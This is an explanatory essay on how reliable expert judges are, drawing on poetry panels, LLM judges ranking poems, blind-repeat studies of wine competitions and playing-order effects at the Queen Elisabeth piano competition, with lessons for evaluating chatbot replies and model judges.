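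In 2019, Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed judge response theory, a way to choose between individual judges rather than kinds of judges. It borrows from the statistics of school tests, where each question has a difficulty and some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. The theory treats poems as the students and judges as the questions.

Each judge has two numbers. Severity is how good a poem must be for the judge to approve of it half the time. Discrimination is how sharply the judge's chance of approving rises as poems get better around that point. For a simple yes-or-no verdict, the model is:

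chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − severity)))

On the quality scale, the average poem is at 0 and nearly all poems fall between −2 and 2. Software uses the full table of verdicts to estimate every poem's quality and every judge's two numbers at the same time.

Suppose an editor can afford two of the three judges below. The last three columns give each judge's chance of approving a weak poem (quality −2), an ordinary one (0) and an excellent one (2).

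| Judge | Severity | Discrimination | Weak | Ordinary | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Ben | −1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Cleo | 1 | 1.5 | 1% | 18% | 82% |

If the editor wants the judges to agree, the best pair is Ana and Ben. Averaged over the three poems, they give the same verdict 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for Ana and Cleo. Cleo also has the lowest discrimination, so she looks like the judge to drop.

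Now suppose the editor wants to pick out the excellent poem. Ana and Ben approve nearly every poem that isn't weak, so the excellent poem and the ordinary one usually tie, and the excellent one gets more approvals only 22 percent of the time. With Ana and Cleo, it gets more approvals 70 percent of the time. Cleo helps because she is undecided about good poems, which Ana nearly always approves.

The best panel depends on which poems the editor needs to tell apart. If the editor only wants to screen out weak poems, Ana and Ben are the better pair, because they put the ordinary poem above the weak one 93 percent of the time, against 81 percent for Ana and Cleo.

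Real judges usually score on a scale, and the full model gives each judge a separate threshold for each step. Myszkowski's software package *jrt* comes with sample ratings by six judges on a five-point scale. Letting each judge space the steps differently lowered a standard measure of fit (lower is better) from 4,414 to 4,023. Letting discrimination vary as well lowered it only to 4,015. In that panel, the judges differed much more in how they used the scale than in how well they told the works apart.

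The basic model assumes that all the judges respond to the same underlying quality. If one judge values warmth and the others value practicality, the software will rate the first judge low on discrimination, although that judge may be very good at detecting warmth. If researchers pooled the ten poets with the 106 students, the software would mostly recover the students' taste, and the poets would look like the weaker judges. The method can help an organiser assemble a panel once they have decided whose standard to use.

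### Crowd workers who preferred the beginners

Computer scientists who build poetry generators often try to avoid that decision by asking ordinary readers specific questions. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether this works on 90 short contemporary poems written by people. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a prestigious American magazine, and 30 from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The other 30 came from the newcomers' section of an online forum, excluding any that a moderator had praised.

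Crowd workers in the United States answered questions based on four published schemes for measuring creativity, with 20 responses per poem for each scheme. They rated quality on a scale from −4 to 4, giving the beginners' poems an average of 1.40, the small magazines' poems 0.67 and the poems from *Poetry* 0.23. They also thought the beginners had more skill and a better understanding of poetry. The poems from *Poetry* scored clearly higher only on novelty.

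Careless workers probably didn't produce this result, because random answers would have given all three groups similar scores. Adding test questions and bonuses for attention didn't change the pattern. The size of the difference between the groups did vary, however. Two of the schemes asked identical questions about quality, and in one of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

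Lamb and colleagues think the workers found the professional poems hard to understand. The poems in *Poetry* are full of allusions, and the magazine publishes a discussion guide to them. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with ten children's poems by professionals such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs. The workers no longer preferred the amateur poems, as expected if difficulty had caused that preference. But they didn't clearly prefer the professional poems either, so making the poems easy to read was not enough to make the workers judge like editors.

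The specific questions don't seem to have helped much. Apart from novelty, the ratings rose and fell together, and the ratings for the poet's skill and for the poet's understanding of poetry correlated at 0.99. Workers who liked a poem apparently gave it high marks for everything. They may have called a poem novel when it confused them.

### Ranking the same poems with language models

A decade later, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave the same 90 poems to two language models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They drew 100 random batches of 15 poems, with five from each source. The model scored every poem in a batch and ranked them from best to worst. A poem earned 15 points for first place and 1 for last, and the researchers averaged its points across its batches. Claude's final ranking on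 quality correlated at 0.87 with the standing of the places where the poems had appeared, and GPT-4o's at 0.82.

Using batches mattered, since the correlation was only 0.57 when Claude ranked all 90 poems at once. When an older version of GPT-4 sorted the poems one at a time into good, medium and bad, it didn't call any of the 90 bad. In the terms of judge response theory, it was a very lenient judge. Ranking removes differences in severity between judges, because every judge has to put some poem last.

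Since there are 30 poems in each group, the correlation of 0.87 means that at least 74 of the 90 were in the right third of Claude's list. Most of the errors were between the two groups of published poems. The table's last column shows the average points each group would get if every batch were in perfect order.

| Where the poem appeared | Crowd's quality rating | Claude's average points | Perfect order |
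|---|---|---|---|
| *Poetry* | 0.23 | 11.65 | 13 |
| Small magazines | 0.67 | 9.06 | 8 |
| Beginners' forum | 1.40 | 3.33 | 3 |

Claude was nearly perfect at spotting the beginners but less good at telling *Poetry* from the small magazines.

Sawicki and colleagues contrast the 0.87 with 0.38 for the best human non-experts. The 0.38 is the correlation for the whole crowd's novelty ratings, not for its most capable members, and novelty was the only question on which the crowd tended to agree with the editors. On quality, the crowd's correlation was −0.33. Reversing its enjoyment ratings would give 0.45, which predicts publication better than its novelty ratings do. The models clearly beat the crowd, but the crowd was easy to beat. Neither study had poets rank the poems, so it isn't known whether an expert panel would have done better or worse than 0.87.

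Publication venue is a useful external check because the editors chose the poems without seeing the ratings. But it mostly measures what editors of literary magazines like and which poets submit to which magazines. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that editors have cultural tastes and biases. Venue also doesn't distinguish between poems in the same group, so the study can't show whether a model would be good at choosing between accomplished poems, as an editor at *Poetry* has to.

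A judge might even sort the three groups without appreciating any of the poems. According to the checklist published with Sawicki and colleagues' paper, earlier research found that professional poems tend to show the influence of Imagism, a modernist movement that favoured plain, concrete images, while amateur poems tend to resemble nineteenth-century verse. A model that simply rated the modern style higher could do well on these 90 poems. The children's poems from the 2015 study would be a good test of this, since accomplished poets still write rhyming verse for children.

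Some evidence suggests that the models were giving one general mark whatever the question. Sawicki and colleagues also asked how innovative each poem was, meaning unlike other poems, and how similar it was to other poems. Claude gave the poems from *Poetry* the highest average on both. On comparable questions, the crowd rated the beginners' poems more typical and less novel, which is at least consistent. In Amabile's terms, Claude's ratings predicted publication well but failed a basic check that they measured distinct qualities.

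The models were also very consistent. When Claude ranked one batch for quality ten times, the ICC for a single run was 0.94. Sawicki and colleagues treat each run as a separate judge and call this inter-rater reliability, but it is closer to repeatability, because all ten rankings came from the same model. Ten runs of Claude share whatever habits its training produced, so they are less independent than ten poets who have read different things.

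### Whether the models had seen the poems

The poems from *Poetry* date from 2013 and 2014 and are publicly archived online, so both models may have been trained on them. The beginners' poems were public too, posted on a forum next to the moderators' comments. A model that had memorised even a little of this material could recognise where a poem came from without judging it.

The poets' names could also have helped the models. The prompt in an early version of the paper has the model list each poem's author and title with its score, but according to the checklist, the models never knew who the authors were. That part of the prompt may only have been a leftover format for file names, but seeing a well-known poet's name would make the task much easier.

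Nobody has shown that memory explains the 0.87. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (2024) looked for a similar effect in a simpler task, identifying a poem's form. It found that having seen the poems in training might improve performance, but the results were inconclusive. The cleanest test would be to repeat the ranking with all names removed, using poems published after the model's training ended. Both models in the ranking study date from the first half of 2024, so a new test should use current ones, which may well be better judges.

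### From human poems to AI writing

AI developers mostly want to judge the work of models, and a judge that rates human poems accurately may be less accurate on poems written by models. Among human poets, a command of the modern style usually comes with years of reading and revision, so a judge can use the style as a rough guide to quality. It is a much weaker guide for poems by a language model, which can produce the style on request.

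In a doctoral thesis, *The Digital Muse* (2025), Sawicki used the same two models to compare AI poems with human ones. The models rated some AI poems as equal to or better than certain groups of the human poems. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o differed considerably in their biases, even though both had sorted the human poems well. Sawicki warns that high scores for AI poems may reflect a preference for "LLM-native" characteristics, and that literary experts need to check them. Sawicki also found plagiarised poems among those first selected as the best from models trained on poets' work. A judge who doesn't recognise the source can't tell that a copied poem isn't original.

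Ordinary readers can't provide the check. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed non-experts AI poems and poems by well-known poets. They identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the AI poems for human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. This fits the crowd workers' preference for beginners' poems, if AI poems are also easier to understand than those by well-known poets.

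In an early comparison of language models with experts, published in 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues used 14 yes-or-no tests of creative writing on 48 short stories averaging about 1,400 words. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) lists the four groups of tests as fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. These are the headings of the older Torrance tests, but here they apply to a finished story instead of a person. According to *Fabula* (2026), a study of a storytelling assistant, models from late 2023 could not apply the 14 tests the way experts did.

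This result doesn't directly contradict the success with poems. The stories were much longer, and answering a specific question about a story is harder than separating poems in *Poetry* from poems on a beginners' forum. The models were also too old to show what current ones can do. But both the models and the crowd workers had specific questions to answer, so the result is a reason not to assume that a rubric (written criteria that tell judges what to score) will make up for a judge's lack of understanding.

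Models have since become better writers, at least by some experts' standards. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models with writers trained in master of fine arts (MFA) programmes. *Fabula* reports that models trained further on particular authors' works could produce short prose in those authors' styles that succeeded with MFA-level judges, who didn't know which pieces were by AI. These judges were human, so the result doesn't show that a model judge would have picked the same passages.

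The difference matters more when developers use a model judge to train another model. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a model judge scores each piece of writing 1 or 0. The trained model reached "excellence rates" of 92 to 97 percent on three measures, ahead of larger models such as GPT-4o. If a judge like this even slightly favors the habits of AI prose, training will reward those habits thousands of times. *Fabula* lists habits that human writers complain about, including clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral.

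A developer could check a model judge by having poets and the model rate the same human and AI poems. The developer should calculate the correlation between their ratings separately for the human poems and the AI poems. If the poets and the model both rated all the human poems above all the AI poems, the overall correlation would be high even if they disagreed completely about which AI poems were best.

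The result also needs comparing with the human ceiling, the highest score a perfect judge could get against noisy human labels. For a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the labels' reliability. With poets like those in the 2008 study, it would be about 0.91 against the average of ten poets and 0.58 against a single poet. A model judge's correlation of 0.5 would therefore be very good against one poet, but against the average of ten it would mean the model was missing much of what the poets agreed on.

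## Wine judges given the same wine three times at the California State Fair

The psychiatrists, designers and poets in the earlier studies scored each item once. They could have disagreed because their standards differed, or because the same judge would have given a different score on another day. An organiser can tell these explanations apart with a blind repeat, giving a judge the same item again without saying so. Wine suits this method because a second glass from the same bottle has no title or first line for the judge to remember.

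Robert Hodgson taught oceanography and statistics at a Californian university and owns a small winery. He began studying competitions because his own wines won at some and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards* quotes his suspicion that the cause was "the inability for any judge to give consistent marks for an identical wine".

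### Three glasses from one bottle

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports tests at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines as a set, called a flight. Three of the glasses held the same wine, poured from one bottle to rule out differences between bottles, such as those caused by a bad cork or a warm warehouse.

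About 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10 percent sometimes gave it scores ranging from bronze to gold. The remaining judges fell in between.

Some of the most consistent judges may have been lucky. A judge who picked at random among no award, bronze, silver and gold would put all three glasses of the wine in the same group one time in 16. Medal groups are also a crude measure of consistency, because a one-point change in score can move a wine into a different group, while a larger change can leave it in the same one.

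Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. A fault such as a smell of vinegar may be easier to recognise each time than a subtle merit. If "no award" covers every score below bronze, the scale could also contribute, because a judge's scores can vary within that range without changing the result.

A later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed a minimum standard of consistency based on weighted kappa. Like ordinary kappa, this measure corrects for luck, but it also gives partial credit for near misses, so confusing silver with gold lowers the score less than confusing no award with gold. Hodgson suggested that an expert should reach 0.7. Fewer than 30 percent of judges did so in both the State Fair data and a separate study by Gawel and Godden. That share depends on the threshold, which is a matter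 of choice.

### Whether awards reflected the wine alone

Hodgson also examined whether a panel's awards depended only on the wine or partly on who was judging. He used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. Because each judge unknowingly scored the same wine more than once, the differences between those scores measure the noise. The analyst can then check whether the differences between wines and between judges are larger than noise alone would produce.

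Suppose the judges on two panels each taste wines X and Y three times. The table gives each judge's average score for each wine. A judge's three scores for a wine are always the average, 2 points above it and 2 points below it.

| Judge | Panel 1, wine X | Panel 1, wine Y | Panel 2, wine X | Panel 2, wine Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 86 | 94 | 83 |
| Second | 89 | 84 | 92 | 81 |
| Third | 91 | 84 | 87 | 88 |
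| Fourth | 89 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| Average | 90 | 85 | 90 | 85 |

The noise is the variance of one judge's three scores for one wine, which is (2² + 0² + 2²) / 2 = 4. In both panels, the wines average 90 and 85, which gives a variance of 12.5 between the averages. Averages vary less than single scores do, so the analysis multiplies 12.5 by the 12 scores behind each average, giving 150. Dividing 150 by the noise gives a ratio of 37.5. If the wines were equally good, the ratio would usually be near 1 and would exceed 4.5 only about one time in 20, so the wines clearly made a difference to the scores.

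The same calculation on the judges' overall averages gives a ratio of 1 in both panels, so there is no sign that some judges were harsher than others. The panels differ in the interaction, the statistical term for how much judges prefer different wines. The interaction ratio is 1 in Panel 1 and 18 in Panel 2, where a ratio above about 3.2 would be unusual.

Both panels would rank X first with the same averages. But in Panel 2, X won because two enthusiasts outweighed two judges who slightly preferred Y. If the organiser had replaced the enthusiasts with people who shared the other judges' taste, Y would have won.

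Hodgson concluded that only about half of the State Fair's panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine. A panel can fail to meet this standard because some judges score more harshly than others, because judges prefer different wines, or because their scores vary too randomly to show the differences between the wines. A panel that appears to meet the standard may still have these problems, because a few repeated glasses provide too little data to detect moderate differences between judges.

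### The same wines at 13 competitions

Hodgson (2009) next compared results for more than 4,000 wines at 13 US competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won at least one gold medal. Of those, 84 percent received no award in at least one other competition.

The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If half the entries at every competition win nothing, a wine that won gold at one and entered three others has an 88 percent chance, by luck alone, of winning nothing in at least one of the three. Even if its quality cut the chance of winning nothing to 30 percent at each competition, it would still have a 66 percent chance of winning nothing at least once.

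The number of golds per wine is more informative. If every wine enters five competitions and has a 12 percent chance of gold at each, about 47 percent of wines will win at least one gold, but only 1.4 percent will win three or more. Now suppose judges everywhere recognise the same top quarter of the wines, which have a 48 percent chance of gold each time, while the rest never win. The total number of golds stays the same, but only 24 percent of wines win any and nearly 12 percent win three or more. Hodgson found that the real counts fitted the first pattern, in which a gold at one competition doesn't change the chance of a gold at another.

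This doesn't prove that individual judges are inconsistent. The judges at each competition could have steady tastes that differ from those of judges elsewhere, or, as Hodgson acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times, wineries might send bottles that aren't uniform. The State Fair experiment is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because its judges gave different scores to wine from the same bottle within a single flight. But it covers only one competition, so it can't show how much of the variation elsewhere comes from inconsistent judges.

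### A rating as one draw from a distribution

*Wine stars and bars* treats a rating as one draw from a hidden distribution, which is different for each judge and each wine. A judge might give the same wine 88 on one tasting and 92 on another, and neither score would be the judge's real opinion of it. Competitions usually collect only one rating from each judge for each wine, since blind repeats within a flight are extremely rare.

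*Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) uses data from blind repeats to show that awards would change if competitions based them on the average of each distribution of scores instead of on a single score. Suppose a gold requires a panel average of 90, and a panel's average for the same wine varies between tastings with a standard deviation of 2. A wine with a long-run average of 89 will win a gold 31 percent of the time, and a wine with a long-run average of 91 will miss out just as often. If the weaker wine is entered in five such competitions, it has an 84 percent chance of winning at least one gold.

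Bodington's model divides ratings into a consensus that judges share, each judge's own taste, and randomness. It estimates all three by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Averaging ratings from more judges reduces the effects of both individual taste and randomness, but telling the two apart requires judges to rate the same wine more than once.

The ratings have some value despite their random variation. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), Bodington examined four tastings and found that judges rated repeats of the same wine more consistently than chance would explain. About a third of the judges were within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds were within two ranks. The results depended on the judges' ability, the tasting procedure and how much the repeated wine differed from the others.

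Inconsistency limits how valid a judge's scores can be. By the same square-root rule that sets the human ceiling, if a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 between sessions, they can't be expected to correlate with true quality above about 0.71. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on its clinician's judgments, but it weighed the test results the same way every time.

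### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A judge who gives every wine an 87 will repeat every score perfectly. In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index, named partly after the statistician William Cochran, that also requires a judge to distinguish between items:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination is the variance of the judge's average scores for the different items, multiplied by the number of repeats. Inconsistency is the average variance of the judge's scores for the same item. The index is the F ratio from an analysis of variance, calculated separately for each judge. A judge scoring at random would get about 1.

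Two invented judges, Dora and Emil, each taste three wines three times. In this example, the wines' true quality is known, and the worst wine is also the sweetest.

| Wine | Dora's scores | Dora's average | Emil's scores | Emil's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, driest | 92, 88, 90 | 90 | 84, 83, 85 | 84 |
| Middling | 85, 87, 89 | 87 | 87, 88, 86 | 87 |
| Worst, sweetest | 84, 86, 82 | 84 | 90, 89, 91 | 90 |

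Each judge's three averages are 84, 87 and 90, which have a variance of 9, so each judge's discrimination is 3 × 9 = 27. Dora's scores for each wine have a variance of 4, so her index is 27 / 4 = 6.75. Emil's have a variance of 1, so his index is 27 / 1 = 27. An organiser using only the index would hire Emil, even though he ranks the wines in exactly the wrong order because he rewards sweetness.

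Weiss and Shanteau recognised this problem and considered a high index necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point in *Expertise in Decision Making* about astrologers, who can reason consistently about the stars without predicting anything about human behaviour.

Researchers have also tried the index on tasks with correct answers. They computed it for 12 experienced golfers using only how far each putt travelled, without the target's location. Ranking the golfers by the index gave a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure, the correlation was 0.46. Among the golfers, closeness to the group's average distances predicted accuracy better than the index did, with a correlation of 0.89. That makes sense when most people are aiming at the same target and are reasonably good at hitting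 it.

The index doesn't always separate experts from beginners. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in flying scenarios. The groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Geography students may know enough about weather to rate storms consistently, even if they don't know how severe a storm an aircraft can withstand.

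Consistency may not carry over between items either. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* tested whether members of the American Association of Wine Economists who were reliable on three hidden glasses of one wine were also reliable on five other wines of the same variety. They largely were for Sauvignon Blanc, but barely for Pinotage, a South African red. An organiser should therefore repeat several different items before calling a judge consistent.

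### Why judges in some fields do better

In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012), Robert Ashton found that wine judges repeated their own judgments less reliably, and agreed with each other less, than professionals in medicine, auditing and other fields did.

Judges who score the same wine inconsistently can't agree closely with one another. Suppose two judges each have a repeatability of 0.5, and their scores correlate at 0.35. Without noise, their scores would correlate at an estimated 0.7 (0.35 divided by 0.5), so their tastes would be fairly similar and most of their apparent disagreement would come from inconsistency. If each judge had a repeatability of 0.9 instead, the estimate would be only 0.39, which would point to a real difference in taste.

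Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist who studied judgment, argued in 1974 that experts should be consistent with themselves and agree with one another. Checking for both can reveal a weak panel, but it doesn't explain how anyone becomes an expert. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that competence depends partly on the task, as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, thinking skills and strategies. In his account, researchers found flawed experts among clinical psychologists and skilled ones among physicists largely because the tasks were different. Experts tend to do well when the task is repetitive, involves things rather than human behaviour, and provides feedback.

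Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of expert intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed that two conditions must hold before an intuitive judgment deserves trust. The environment must be predictable enough to contain stable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and prompt, clear feedback.

Some neonatal nurses could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers identified the cues the nurses were using, including some that the medical literature hadn't described. The signs of infection were real, and later tests could show a nurse whether a suspicion had been right. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he knew each one well, but statistics from the training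 school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. He remained confident in his individual judgments even after this feedback, which is one reason confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Wine meets some of these conditions. Judges are assessing a thing rather than a person's behaviour, and they taste a lot of it. But no later event shows a judge that a wine deserved silver instead of gold. The main feedback comes from other judges, which can teach a newcomer to agree with them without making anyone's verdicts more valid. Judges can get better feedback on faults, because a laboratory can measure many of the chemicals that cause them. A trainer can also add a known amount of one to a glass, ask whether the judge notices it, and reveal the answer immediately.

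Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that competition judges have too little training in sensory perception to give repeatable evaluations. If so, more training should make them more consistent. It might help them less in choosing among excellent wines, because the trainer has no correct answer to give them.

### The defence of wine judges

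Robert Small, chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine competition, called the conclusion that everything was chance "hogwash". His competition selects winemakers and other skilled tasters as judges, and there is evidence that such people do better than chance. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) examined 54 judges who rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with other judges' ratings, and only about 10 percent of judges were indistinguishable from people rating at random.

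This is compatible with Hodgson's findings, because judges can agree on which wines are poor and still disagree about which of the good ones deserve gold. Agreement about the poor wines is enough to produce a positive correlation across thousands of entries. Wineries paid $75 for each entry in the 2009 Los Angeles competition and had little reason to enter wines they thought were bad. When entries are close in quality, very little noise in a judge's scores is enough to put them in the wrong order.

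Competitions may also be better at detecting faults than at identifying great wines. InDaily's *Wine judging is not a science* (2013), by an Australian wine judge, explains that most medals at a typical regional show would be bronze, which indicates a technically sound wine with no overt faults. This fits Hodgson's finding that judges were more consistent when scoring wines they disliked. A shopper could reasonably take a bronze as a sign of competent winemaking but doubt that a gold means much more.

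The conditions are also difficult, because thirty wines is a long flight and alcohol, tannin and tiredness all dull the palate. Bodington's *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* lists other influences that remain after an organiser hides the label and price, including a wine's position in the tasting, its temperature and how much air it has had. Three glasses from one bottle might not taste quite the same. These are good reasons not to call the judges frauds, but they don't make the medals more trustworthy, since the judges taste the other wines in the flight under the same conditions. The remedy is shorter flights or more tastings of each wine.

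Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected that Hodgson's comparison of 13 competitions mixed well-run contests with badly run ones. A gold from a good contest could be meaningful but look random in the pooled data. Roberts conceded that consumers have nowhere to find out which contests are good. Organizers who want to show that their contest is well run could hide repeated wines in its flights and publish the results.

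### Repeating chatbot replies

AI developers can check how consistently people rate chatbot replies by showing them the same reply more than once without telling them. Text is harder to disguise than wine, because a rater may remember a striking reply and repeat the earlier score. Leaving several weeks between ratings and mixing the repeats with many new replies would help. Researchers at Duke have asked scientists to rate the same research ideas twice.

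The repeats should include good, middling and bad replies, so that the developer can also measure discrimination. A rater who gives nearly every reply the same score, as Expert C did for boundaries, would match most of those scores in a second round even if they reassigned the same set of scores at random. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index of such random scores would be near 1.

A model judge can easily score the same reply hundreds of times in separate sessions. But developers can set many models to give nearly the same output every time, which can raise the index without improving the model's judgment. A more demanding test would change something irrelevant, such as the reply's layout, and check whether the score changed.

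Raters' ability to become more expert depends on the feedback they get. Someone who rates replies to invented messages, as the psychiatrists did, never learns how a patient fared. A developer could follow up with real users who consent and tell the raters what happened to those users.

If raters resemble wine judges, they may be more reliable at rejecting bad replies than at ranking good ones. Rejecting replies would work best for faults that someone can check, such as a wrong dose or an invented crisis line number. It would not have settled the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries, because they disagreed about what should count as a fault.

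## Playing order at the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, and other anchoring effects

Averaging many scores reduces random errors, such as the wine judges' inconsistency, but not errors that every judge shares. If every member of a jury is stricter at the start of a contest, adding jurors won't help whoever performs first. To detect this kind of error, researchers need a contest in which something irrelevant to quality varies by chance. The Queen Elisabeth Competition, a contest for young classical musicians in Brussels, is a good case because its organisers draw lots for the playing order.

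### A lottery among pianists

About 85 pianists enter each Queen Elisabeth piano competition. Twelve reach the final, where two play each evening for six evenings. The organisers draw lots before the first round, and the pianists keep the same order until the end. The order doesn't depend on talent, so the evening a finalist plays shouldn't predict their rank.

Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the evening on which pianists played affected their results. The table gives their counts for 11 competitions between 1952 and 1991, as reprinted in Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), *Nominees, winners, and losers*. If the evening made no difference, each cell would hold about seven pianists.

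| Final rank | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Evening 4 | Evening 5 | Evening 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Four of the 22 pianists who played on a first evening finished in the top four (18 percent), compared with 11 of the 22 who played on a fifth evening (50 percent). Flôres and Ginsburgh found a statistically significant effect of the evening, which was much weaker in the violin competition.

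Comparing only the best and worst of six evenings exaggerates the effect. In a chi-square test on all 18 counts, luck alone would produce a table this uneven more than one time in ten. The evidence for a gradual drift in favor of later evenings is somewhat better. The last three evenings produced 28 of the 44 top-four finishers and the first three produced 16, a gap that luck would match or exceed about one time in 20. The fifth evening doesn't fit this pattern, because 8 of its pianists finished in the bottom four.

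Position within an evening also seems to matter. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, reports that pianists who opened an evening were less likely to rank near the top. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, found both patterns in the piano and violin finals from 1956 to 1999. The two studies cover many of the same competitions, so their results are only partly independent.

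Ginsburgh's explanation is that the judges have to learn the music too. Every finalist plays a concerto composed for the occasion, and the judges may become less severe as they get used to it. They also enter their grades each evening and can't change them later, so a judge who grades cautiously on the first evening can't correct for it on the sixth.

The orchestra, which also has to learn the concerto, is another possible cause. If it plays better by the fifth evening, the later pianists may give better performances. The lottery rules out differences in talent between early and late pianists, but not differences in how well they performed. A jury could therefore score each performance accurately and still rank the pianists unfairly.

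Glejser and Heyndels also found that women ranked lower in the piano competitions, that Soviet finalists ranked higher before 1990, and that musicians who chose a popular concerto ranked lower, especially on the violin. These results are harder to interpret than the effect of playing order, which is drawn by lot. The jurors could have been biased, or the groups could have played differently.

According to the Queen Elisabeth Competition's *The competition proceedings*, the jury has ranked only the first six finalists since 1995. The jury therefore doesn't have to make fine distinctions between the others, but playing order could still determine who comes sixth and who goes unranked.

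### When a verdict causes success

Pianists who rank high in the Queen Elisabeth competition tend to have better careers. The jury may be good at spotting talent, or a high rank may itself bring concerts and recording contracts. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) used the lottery that sets the playing order to separate these explanations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pianists who open an evening finish two places lower on average than those who play second, and that years later critics rate the openers 4 points lower on average. A lottery sets the playing order, so the two groups are equally talented on average and talent can't explain the 4 points. If playing order affects the later ratings only through rank, each place lost lowers a pianist's rating by 2 points. Economists call a chance factor used this way an instrument.

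Ginsburgh reports results for 132 finalists. Twelve critics rated each musician from 0 (unknown) to 4 (outstanding), for a maximum of 48 points. Each higher place in the final was associated with about 1.5 more points in a simple comparison and 2.35 more when estimated with the instrumental variable. Ginsburgh also counted how many of three record catalogues listed each musician. Each higher place was associated with 0.09 more catalogues in the simple comparison and 0.19 more with the instrumental variable.

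The estimate rose once the lottery removed talent from the comparison, whereas it should have fallen if talent explained much of the link between rank and success. The estimate's margin of error, from about 1.0 to 3.7 points, is too wide to show that the increase is real, but the results are compatible with the rank itself producing the whole link.

The method has two weak points. Ginsburgh used gender as an instrumental variable alongside playing order, and gender could affect a career directly, for example if record companies preferred to sign men. Playing order might also affect careers directly, because if opening pianists really did play worse, concert promoters in the hall could have noticed.

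Later success is therefore a biased check on the judges' verdict, because the verdict helps to cause that success. A developer would have the same problem if it promoted the chatbot its raters preferred and then cited that chatbot's popularity as proof that the raters were right. It would learn more by randomly assigning half of its users to each version, without publicising the raters' verdict.

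This kind of contamination usually favours the winner, so a winner's later failure is more informative than its success. Ginsburgh and Weyers compared 66 years of best-picture Oscars with 15 lists of the greatest films, most of them from the late 1990s. In 31 of those years, another nominee appeared on more lists than the winner. An Oscar probably helps people remember a film, so the Academy may have done even worse than it appears. Ginsburgh and Weyers recommend honouring all the nominees equally, since the winner is often no better than the rest. But a random choice among five nominees would miss the best one about four times in five, so the Academy did far better than chance.

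Another way to check a jury's decisions is to see how its winners do in later competitions. Asmat, Borowiecki and Law (2023), in *Do experts and laypersons differ?*, studied 370 editions of international music competitions and found that the jury and the audience preferred the same musician only 38 percent of the time. Winning an audience prize predicted winning later competitions, but winning the jury's first prize did not. If anything, a first prize should impress the next jury, so this result is evidence against the juries' judgment, but it isn't decisive because first-prize winners may go on to enter harder competitions.

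### Order effects in other contests

Performing early isn't always a disadvantage. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, analysed 41 Eurovision Song Contests held before viewers began voting by telephone. Later songs generally did better, but the opening song did about as well as the last one. In a typical contest of 18 songs, both finished roughly two places higher than the song performed second. Eurovision juries heard all the songs before they voted, so, unlike the jury in Brussels, they could reconsider their first impressions.

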